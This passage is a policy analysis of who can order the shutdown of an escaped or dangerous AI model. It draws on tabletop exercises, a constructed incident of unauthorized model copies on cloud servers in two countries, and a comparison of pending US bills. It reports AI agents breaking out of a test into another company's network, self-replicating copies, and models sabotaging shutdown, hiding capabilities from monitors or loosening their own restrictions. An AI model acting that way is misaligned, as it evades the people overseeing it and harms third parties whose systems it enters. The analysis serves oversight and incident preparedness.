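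Someone must also decide when the government's emergency powers over the lab end. Allen had a pressure gauge, and at first he extended the test of the well's cap one day at a time. For an escaped agent, the coordinator could end the emergency once the lab had accounted for every server and password the agent had used, an outsider had checked the list, and the lab had notified the victims. Until then, the orders could expire every few days unless the coordinator renewed them in writing. After a theft of weights, the coordinator could release the lab once it had closed the hole in its network, and leave the search for copies to the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

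## Testing the arrangement with exercises and a worked incident

American nuclear plants have to practise responding to emergencies with state and local officials. As of December 2026, no federal law appears to require AI labs to do the same. But since 2024, governments and research organisations have run dozens of exercises in which officials and experts act out an AI crisis. RAND alone ran nine scenarios 52 times in total in about a year, according to its researcher Rich Girven.

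### Exercises with companies in the room

CISA held the first federal exercise on an AI incident in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

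CISA used its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* to learn how companies and the government would share information. The objectives did not include settling who could order a shutdown. CISA concentrated on incidents that endanger an AI system, or other systems that depend on it, so the exercise probably would not have covered an agent attacking a stranger's computers. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and CISA published the finished version in January 2025.

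The labs also rehearse in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing to brief Congress is sensible, but it won't help an engineer get a cloud company to disconnect a server at night.

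### Officials who needed the companies

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents in which participants played the president's senior national-security advisers. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first half, unknown attackers have hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure controls across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents under nobody's control, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

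The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In every run, players questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale without the companies that built and operated them. They also expected to need the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the agents were doing, and perhaps the labs to explain how the agents worked. The people playing the country's most senior officials had plenty of formal authority but depended on companies to carry out their decisions.

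European officials had similar trouble in three exercises with a different scenario. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

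The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They couldn't reliably judge the model's risks themselves and had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. American officials could face the same embarrassment if their government buys shares in the labs.

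The exercise closest to this subject took place in Washington in April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes its scenario, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. Participants played foreign governments and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". It also seemed impossible to him to write a plan that covered every contingency. In its account, the institute does not report who ended up giving the orders.

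Players may also want to ignore the rules. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which some players thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive advantage. They favoured an aggressive response that would have required "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. This is an argument for giving officials a fast legal route in advance, since they may otherwise improvise their own.

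### How much a role-play can prove

Players in a role-play don't lose money, jobs or relatives, and the organisers decide how the AI behaves. RAND's scenario had agents spreading worldwide, but that isn't evidence of how fast real agents would spread. The players had only government roles, so the exercise could not show whether a lab would obey an order or whether a judge would uphold it.

The choice of players matters too. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in RAND's four runs on rogue agents, and analysts filled the rest. One run had only one official. RAND's list of invited departments does not include Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, although CISA would probably do much of the work of helping victims.

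The exercises are better evidence of gaps. If they show that experienced officials don't know whether anyone can shut down a dangerous system, that is useful even if the scenario is far-fetched. A group of 36 experts from 12 countries, including some from frontier labs and government testing institutes, reached a similar conclusion through discussion alone when they met in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), many organisations have response plans that they have never tested, and confusion about authority wastes time in a crisis. The group also noted that the government institutes with the most technical knowledge can't enforce anything, while regulators with enforcement powers often lack that knowledge.

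Almost every group asked for a plan, which is unsurprising from people who had just struggled through a crisis without one. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident-response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. Washington may produce a plan soon, since the Super Intelligence Force's report, due in February 2027, will reportedly cover how the government should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

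### Experts who can't arrive in time

RAND's players wanted people who could quickly work out what an AI agent was and what it could do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of where such people work and how quickly the government could call them in.

The government has some AI safety and security researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the national laboratories, but these teams are small and overstretched. The frontier labs employ hundreds. Others work at universities, federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

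Even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months, and each has a drawback:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the government can borrow an expert and share the cost with the expert's employer, but not if the employer is a for-profit company. That excludes the labs.
- An agency can appoint a lab's employee as an expert or consultant, but the appointee can't do work that the agency's regular staff already do.
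- Schedule A, an exemption from normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost, so the expert might have to accept a large pay cut.

Many experts would then need a security clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest ones can take more than a year. Foreign nationals, who make up a significant part of the American AI workforce, can't get the clearances that much of this work would require. Past drug use may rule out others. Lab employees often own shares or options in their employer, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks of government service. Labs may also not want to lend their staff, since they need their best people most during a crisis.

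The conflict-of-interest rules matter here because an OpenAI engineer advising the White House on an OpenAI incident would be judging their own employer, and an Anthropic engineer would be judging a rival. Experts from nonprofits and research centres are a better choice for the first night, although some of these organisations also do paid or voluntary work with the labs.

LawAI's main proposal is a reserve of experts with clearances who train together and can report for duty quickly. The June memorandum told the government's personnel office to start work on something similar. Until such a reserve exists, the most practical of LawAI's other ideas is probably to pay outside organisations a retainer so that their staff are ready immediately. If an agency waits until an incident starts to look for an adviser, the incident will almost certainly be over before the adviser is authorised to start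 work.

### A constructed incident at two cloud companies

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control and very little about how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control. The incident below is invented, but the laws and institutions in it are those of December 2026.

At 9 p.m. on a Friday, a lab in San Francisco discovers that two copies of one of its models are running without permission on rented servers. One server is in Virginia and belongs to an American cloud company, and the other is in Frankfurt and belongs to a German one. The lab sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The copies have hurt nobody so far, and nobody knows whether a person is controlling them.

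| Hour | Who decides, and on what authority | Who can only ask | Deadline running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab decides about its own systems, as their owner | The lab, if it wants the cloud companies to act | Five days to tell the EU's AI Office, under the Code of Practice |
| 2 | Each cloud company decides about its own servers, under its contract with the customer | The lab and CISA | The same, and perhaps 24 hours for the German company to warn its regulator |
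| 6 | The FBI can require the American company to preserve records, under federal law | The FBI in Germany; the Super Intelligence Force everywhere | The same |
| 24 | German police can act in Frankfurt, under German law | The White House and the AI Office, if they want the Frankfurt server off | California's 24-hour limit expires, if the incident qualifies and threatens imminent death or serious injury |
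| 72 | The lab decides whether to resume work on the model, as its owner | Everyone else | Two days left to tell the AI Office |

At hour 0, the lab can't shut down the copies itself, because they are on other companies' machines. It can change its passwords, save its logs and pause the original model, but breaking into the rented servers to delete the copies would probably be a crime. Containment therefore depends on two companies that may never have planned for this, one of which may compete with the lab.

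At hour 2, a stranger asks the duty staff at both cloud companies to cut off a paying customer. Standard contracts generally let a cloud company suspend an account that is fraudulent or endangers others, but the staff have to believe the caller, and criminals make calls like this too. The American company saves a copy of the server's disk and suspends the account an hour later. Staff at the German company, where it is Saturday morning, want to hear from their customer or the police first.

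The lab asks for the saved disk, but US privacy law limits what a cloud company may hand over from a customer's files. The lab may have to wait for federal agents to get a warrant before anyone can examine the copy of its own model.

By hour 6, the lab has called the FBI, CISA and the Super Intelligence Force. The FBI can send the American company a letter that obliges it to preserve the customer's records for 90 days while agents seek a court order. The FBI can also ask for help with Frankfurt through a 24-hour network of police contacts under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Both tools exist for criminal investigations, so they fit this incident awkwardly if the copies have no human accomplice.

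At hour 24, the Frankfurt server is still running. No American official can order the German company that runs it to switch it off, and a military cyber operation against an ally's server would be an extraordinary step. German police law generally allows officers to avert a concrete danger even if nobody has committed a crime. A police officer in Frankfurt may therefore have clearer authority over this copy than the president has over the one in Virginia. The officer would still need evidence of danger, and most of that evidence is in San Francisco.

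The AI Office can question the lab and eventually fine it, but its powers over AI models do not let it disconnect a cloud company's server. The German cloud company may have its own duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 for significant incidents. One customer's misuse probably doesn't qualify. At hour 30, German police persuade the company to suspend the account.

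At hour 72, on Monday evening, the lab believes that no copies are left. It wants to start using the model again on Tuesday and doesn't need anyone's permission. It may not have had to file any reports yet. The Future Society notes that "reporting is not response", and here the response would have ended before the first clear reporting deadline.

### The price of waiting

So far the copies have stayed where they were. Suppose instead that they make more copies, and their number doubles every six hours. An official who waits a day for an order would then have 16 times as many copies to find.

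In general, if the copies double every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies them by 2 to the power of *t*/*d*. The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Copies double every | After 6 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4 times as many | 256 times | About 17 million times |
| 6 hours | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 12 hours | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
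| 24 hours | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Never | No change | No change | No change |

These doubling times are assumptions. The largest figure is impossible because each copy of a frontier model needs expensive chips, so growth would slow as the money or spare chips ran out. The table is therefore more useful for a delay of a few hours than for one of several days.

A partial shutdown gains little time if the remaining copies keep multiplying. If half the copies are in Virginia and half in Frankfurt, suspending only the American account removes half of them. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, the total is back where it started six hours later. Removing 90% of the copies gains only about 20 hours.

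In the constructed incident, the American company acts at hour 3 and the German one at hour 30. If the copy in Frankfurt doubled every six hours, there would be 32 copies by then. If both companies had acted at hour 8, they would have had about five copies to remove between them. Delaying the American company's response by five hours would have been worthwhile if it got the German company to act 22 hours sooner.

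Delay also makes the legal work harder. A judge can easily describe two servers in a warrant, but several hundred accounts at a dozen companies are much harder to describe, and some would probably belong to innocent customers. At hour 2, the worst result of a false alarm is that one customer loses a server for the weekend. This is a strong argument for letting cloud companies suspend suspicious accounts immediately and hear customers' objections afterwards.

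If the copies never multiply, waiting a day is much less dangerous, although a single copy could still do harm. The people deciding at hour 2 wouldn't know which row of the table described their situation.

### Decisions without a clear owner

Several decisions in the constructed incident had no clear owner, or had one with power over only part of the problem:

- **Which government agency leads.** The FBI would have a good claim if a person was controlling the copies. If nobody was, no federal plan names a lead.
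- **When to switch off the servers.** Each cloud company could choose its own moment, but nobody could make both act together.
- **Whether to save evidence first.** The lab, the FBI and the cloud company could each want something different, and a cloud company that switched off its server before the FBI's letter arrived would have settled the matter alone.
- **What to do about a cloud company that refuses.** German police might have had an answer in Frankfurt. In Virginia, officials would have needed evidence of a crime or some other legal ground.
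- **How dangerous the model is.** No agency had the job of giving the White House or the German police an opinion independent of the lab's.
- **Whether to warn other cloud companies.** CISA could have sent a warning, but only the lab could describe what to look for, and nobody could make it share those details.
- **Whether customers may keep using the original model.** The lab would decide, even if the copies had revealed a flaw that the original shared.
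- **When the incident is over.** The lab could say that it had found every copy, but no outsider had the job of checking before it resumed work.

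## Judging the current proposals

As of December 2026, two bills in Congress would let a federal official order a lab to stop running a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Either would be clearer than the mixture of export controls, contracts and pressure that officials use now. But neither would clearly have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which lawmakers cited as a reason to act.

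### The proposals and their status

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise it lapses when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control.

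The FRONTIER Act is a much longer bill that covers audits, reporting and safety plans as well as emergencies. Its main sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but the sponsors had not released its text by the end of the month.

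Moran has also introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make labs report incidents to the Commerce Department but wouldn't let anyone order a shutdown. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have moved since. Lieu plans to introduce another bill on testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to Saxena's *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (2026).

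In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training.

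OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that CAISI, the federal testing centre since renamed CAISSI, test the most capable models before public release. The centre would recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

### Six questions

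Any emergency power over a lab has to settle what triggers it, who decides, what that person may order, how fast the order takes effect, who reviews it, and when the company gets control back. The five proposals with the most detail answer as follows:

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Incident Reporting Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened outside testing | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar harm, from a shorter list of causes | Signs of lost control, theft of weights, a dangerous capability or a near-miss | The planned release of a highly capable model |
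| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director | The Secretary of Commerce | A judge in Washington, D.C. | The lab | The lab, after advice from the federal testing centre |
| Possible orders | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Blocking release or use | Handing over reports and records | None |
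| Speed | As soon as the Secretary finds that an incident has occurred | On delivery, without warning if necessary | After the judge agrees | A report within 7 days, sooner if harm is imminent | A test within a deadline set by law |
| Review | The Secretary within five days of an appeal; also a federal appeals court | A Commerce hearing; a federal court only after a final order | The judge, in advance | No shutdown order to review | No order to review |
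| Return of control | No date | After 45 days at most, unless a final order adds 90 days at a time | Presumably when the judge lifts the order | The lab never loses it | The lab never loses it |

The bills differ most in what must happen before an official can act, whether a judge reviews the order before or after it is issued, and how the order ends.

### What has to go wrong first

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can act only after one of four things has happened:

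- Something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system has hidden a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system has escaped control, for example by subverting those tools, loosening its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

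Only one of these four requires anyone to have suffered harm, which is a clear improvement on SB 53. But all four count only if they occur outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

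A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The government's reading seems more sensible, but officials would not want to argue the point while agents were loose in another company's network.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the sponsors probably didn't have that breach in mind when they wrote the exception. Deleting the exception would require testers, who provoke bad behaviour on purpose, to file a report each time they succeeded. Ending the exception once a model reaches a system outside the test would be better.

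The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any incident occurs if training, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an act such as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

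This works well for a dangerous capability that a lab finds in testing. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the lab was about to release it, the Secretary could stop the release. The Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security no power in that case, because nothing would have happened yet.

The FRONTIER Act works less well for an escape like OpenAI's. OpenAI would have had to report the escape within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had lost control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the Secretary could have ordered a halt only after finding a risk of catastrophe. A determined official might have argued that agents with stolen passwords and administrator-level access could foreseeably do a billion dollars of damage. More cautious officials would probably have asked OpenAI what it planned to do instead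 of ordering a halt.

Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold but a shorter list of causes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that could help someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon apparently wouldn't qualify on that ground.

A high threshold is reasonable for an order that could keep a company's main product off the market for months, but too high for one that pauses a single test over a weekend. A bill could allow a short pause whenever a model breaks into an outside system without instruction, and require evidence of a catastrophic risk only for a longer one. Neither bill has graduated thresholds like these, although the Kill Switch Act requires the response to be proportionate to the incident.

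Both bills could also miss some labs. The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if its system needed more than $100 million of computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million the year before, so it could miss a new lab with an extremely capable model and no customers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue threshold, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it, which seems backwards because better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing.

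### Which department would hold the power

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA knows how to help the victims of a cyberattack, but it is short of staff and has little experience of judging models. Commerce has the federal testing centre, and the FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary for AI Security. Commerce therefore seems better placed to decide whether a model is dangerous, and CISA to work out who has been hurt.

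If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a step unless it expressly referred to the act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore act on smaller dangers but might have to leave the worst ones to Commerce.

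That clause would also limit the improvised powers that officials used in 2026. If Commerce sent another letter like the one that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and the real reason was a catastrophic risk, the company could ask a court to declare the letter unenforceable. Officials could try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to the technology. A judge would then have to decide why they had really acted, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case.

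The FRONTIER Act would allow broader orders. The Secretary could stop training as well as use, restrict only certain users or purposes, and cover later models trained largely on the first model's outputs. An order would normally cover modified versions too, which would help with leftover versions like the one OpenAI overlooked in July.

The Kill Switch Act handles evidence better than the FRONTIER Act. A lab that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell the model's users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section does not explicitly require labs to preserve evidence, although Commerce could perhaps make preservation a condition of lifting the order.

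A lab that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act and $10 million under the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which would probably concern an executive more than either fine.

One clause in the Kill Switch Act could weaken it considerably. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company fixes the defect within 30 days of finding it, the Act treats the violation as if it had not happened. This is fair to a company whose paperwork is lost because of a software error, but it might also protect a lab whose shutdown mechanism failed when officials ordered a shutdown. The sponsors could easily exclude that case.

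### A judge before the order or after it

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington, D.C. could halt a model only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic. Under the two bills in Congress, an official issues the order first and the company can challenge it later.

Requiring the government to get a judge's approval first protects a lab against an official with a grudge. The government would have to present evidence before it did any damage, and it could not win simply by keeping a product offline until a rival overtook it. The evidence might also be better, because the lab's engineers could point out mistakes. In the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, the government's experts nearly reopened a well that was safe to leave shut.

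Requiring a court order slows the response. A judge can issue a temporary order in about a day, but an agent that copies itself could spread a long way in that time. A lab can always stop its own model without a court, so the delay matters only when the lab refuses or does too little. Such refusals may be rare, but they are the main reason to have the power to compel a lab.

Whether an official should need approval before acting therefore depends on the decision. When a lab and the government disagree about releasing a model, nobody outside the lab has it yet, and the release can wait for a hearing. Requiring prior approval does little harm in such disputes, and Anthropic's draft seems to have been written largely for them. When an agent is already attacking someone, an official needs to be able to act before getting approval.

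How soon a judge can review the order after it is issued also matters, and the two bills differ on this. Under the Kill Switch Act, a lab can go to the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days. Within 48 hours of the order, it can also ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and no response counts as a refusal. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request.

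Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary first issues a provisional order, and can do so before completing a technical assessment. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the government must show that it has adequate evidence. The department has 30 days to decide. Courts may not review the provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional.

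If Commerce halted a model on March 1 and the lab asked for a hearing that day, Commerce could take until March 31 to decide. If it then issued a final order, the lab could sue, and the court would have up to ten days to set a schedule. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse instead, the lab would have lost more than a month of business without any ordinary review by a judge. By comparison, the steel companies got a Supreme Court ruling in less than eight weeks in 1952.

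This delay is hard to justify. A month is much longer than Commerce needs to contain an agent, and long enough to punish a company. A lab might want to argue, as Anthropic successfully did in California, that officials were retaliating against it for its public criticism. The exception may not cover that claim, because it concerns how officials used the law, not whether the law is constitutional. A better rule would let the official act immediately but end the order after a few days unless a judge extended it.

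### Getting the model back

The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. The Secretary could cancel an order, or a court could strike it down, but the lab would not know what it had to fix to get the order lifted. After a serious incident, an official would be blamed for allowing a restart that went wrong but would seldom face the same criticism for waiting, so an order could last long after the danger had passed.

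The FRONTIER Act handles this much better. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repairs that could remove the danger. The lab can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. Commerce must also publish final orders, with redactions for security and trade secrets, so outsiders could judge whether the reasons made sense.

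For a restart after an escape, these rules resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of approving a reactor's return to service, but they apply only once the Secretary has issued an order. Under all of these proposals, a lab that shut down a test on its own, as OpenAI did in July 2026, could still restart it without asking anyone first.

### Too much power, or too little

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported a worry that a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act would also stop work at businesses that depend on AI. The concern is reasonable, since a hospital or bank could lose a system it relies on because of an incident elsewhere. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could require labs to prepare a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier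 version would help if it didn't share the fault. Businesses already face this risk without a new law. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight.

Labs also want one national rule instead of 50. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal rule override state laws on the same risks. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, and Lieu opposes making federal standards the maximum states can require. A single reporting form would save a lab time during an incident. But if the federal rule were weaker, California could lose its own source of information about labs in the state. The governor's general emergency powers would probably remain, because the FRONTIER Act exempts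 laws that don't single out AI developers.

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates it, since the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred and must respond in proportion. But Charles has a point, because the definition of a lost-control incident is loose. It covers a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which AI agents do fairly often in small ways, so an official looking for a reason to act against a company could probably find one.

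Civil libertarians also have reason to worry about privacy. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could check a shutdown by inspecting the site and the model's activity records, which may contain customers' conversations. The bill exempts what labs submit from public-records laws but doesn't limit how long officials can keep it. The Incident Reporting Act lets Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It forbids governments to use the reports to regulate or penalise the lab, but doesn't give the lab's customers similar protection. Congress could fix this by requiring labs to remove customers' data where possible and by limiting what officials may do with the rest.

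People who want stronger powers directed most of their anger at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the company's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

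Hashim's argument is plausible, because Commerce needed only a letter in June, whereas under the draft it would have had to persuade a judge. Anthropic could reply that the letter worked mainly because the company chose to switch both models off for everyone, and that a clear statute would hold up better against a lab determined to fight. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the threshold had to be so high. Amodei's November plan, which includes a power to block risky training, moves partway towards the critics' position.

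With a lower threshold, officials could act more often, so they would be wrong more often and could more easily threaten a company over an unrelated matter. These risks are a good reason to keep the minor orders short rather than to do without them.

### Reports that arrive too late to help

The Secretary of Homeland Security can't order a shutdown without knowing about the incident. The Kill Switch Act gives a lab 15 days to report one, so the order could come two weeks after the incident. The Incident Reporting Act allows seven days and the FRONTIER Act 72 hours. Ortega, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, proposed 24 hours. That is the best of these deadlines for a fast-moving incident, but it is still too long if an agent is still active.

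The Incident Reporting Act has the best list of what to report. It includes theft or credible attempted theft of model weights, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and cases where only luck prevented serious harm. It excludes behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, but only if customers aren't using the model yet and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act the same way in use. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and into another company, which no test had asked them to do, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

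The bill also deals sensibly with the fear of lawsuits. Like CIRCIA, it would keep the report itself out of court without shielding the lab from other evidence. Agencies could use the report to respond to a danger. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an incident that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The weakness is that Commerce could do little else with the information, because it could require "corrective action" only for breaches of the reporting rules.

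OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would require reports of incidents involving deployed models. About a week earlier, the company's research agents had first reached the internet without permission. Those models were never for sale, so the reporting rule would not have covered them.

### What no proposal covers

None of these proposals would clearly let a US official order a cloud company to switch off an escaped copy of a model. The Kill Switch Act's orders bind the company that operates and sells the system. A FRONTIER Act order also binds anyone who knows about the order and helps the lab break it, which could include the lab's own cloud provider. But if an agent has rented a server with a stolen credit card, the company that owns the server isn't helping the lab. In the constructed incident, both copies were on servers like that.

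The two bills also do little to ensure that victims are warned. The Kill Switch Act would make a lab notify the users of its model, but the model's victims may not be users. A bank, for example, could be attacked without being a customer of the lab. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't require the lab to warn the bank. One sentence in either bill could fix this by making the lab warn everyone whose systems its model appears to have entered.

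Officials would also still be unable to resolve a theft of model weights by giving the lab an order. The FRONTIER Act and the Incident Reporting Act would usefully require a report even if the theft had hurt nobody, but the response would still depend on the FBI, the intelligence agencies and perhaps other governments. A US order would have no direct force over a thief's server abroad.

The bills would also give officials more work without fixing the shortage of government expertise that CNAS warned about. None of the three bills sets aside money for an emergency response team. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing outside expertise, because it would require the largest labs to hire government-licensed assessors with continuing access to their staff and systems. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The assessors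 would already know the lab when an incident began, but the lab would be paying them, and the bill doesn't assign them to advise officials during the response.

Congress could add that duty and pay for it during an emergency. It could also fund a small team at the federal testing centre that trains with CISA and the labs. Without such a team, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown as soon as the Kill Switch Act became law, but CISA's inspectors would probably depend on the lab's engineers to explain how to verify that the model was off.
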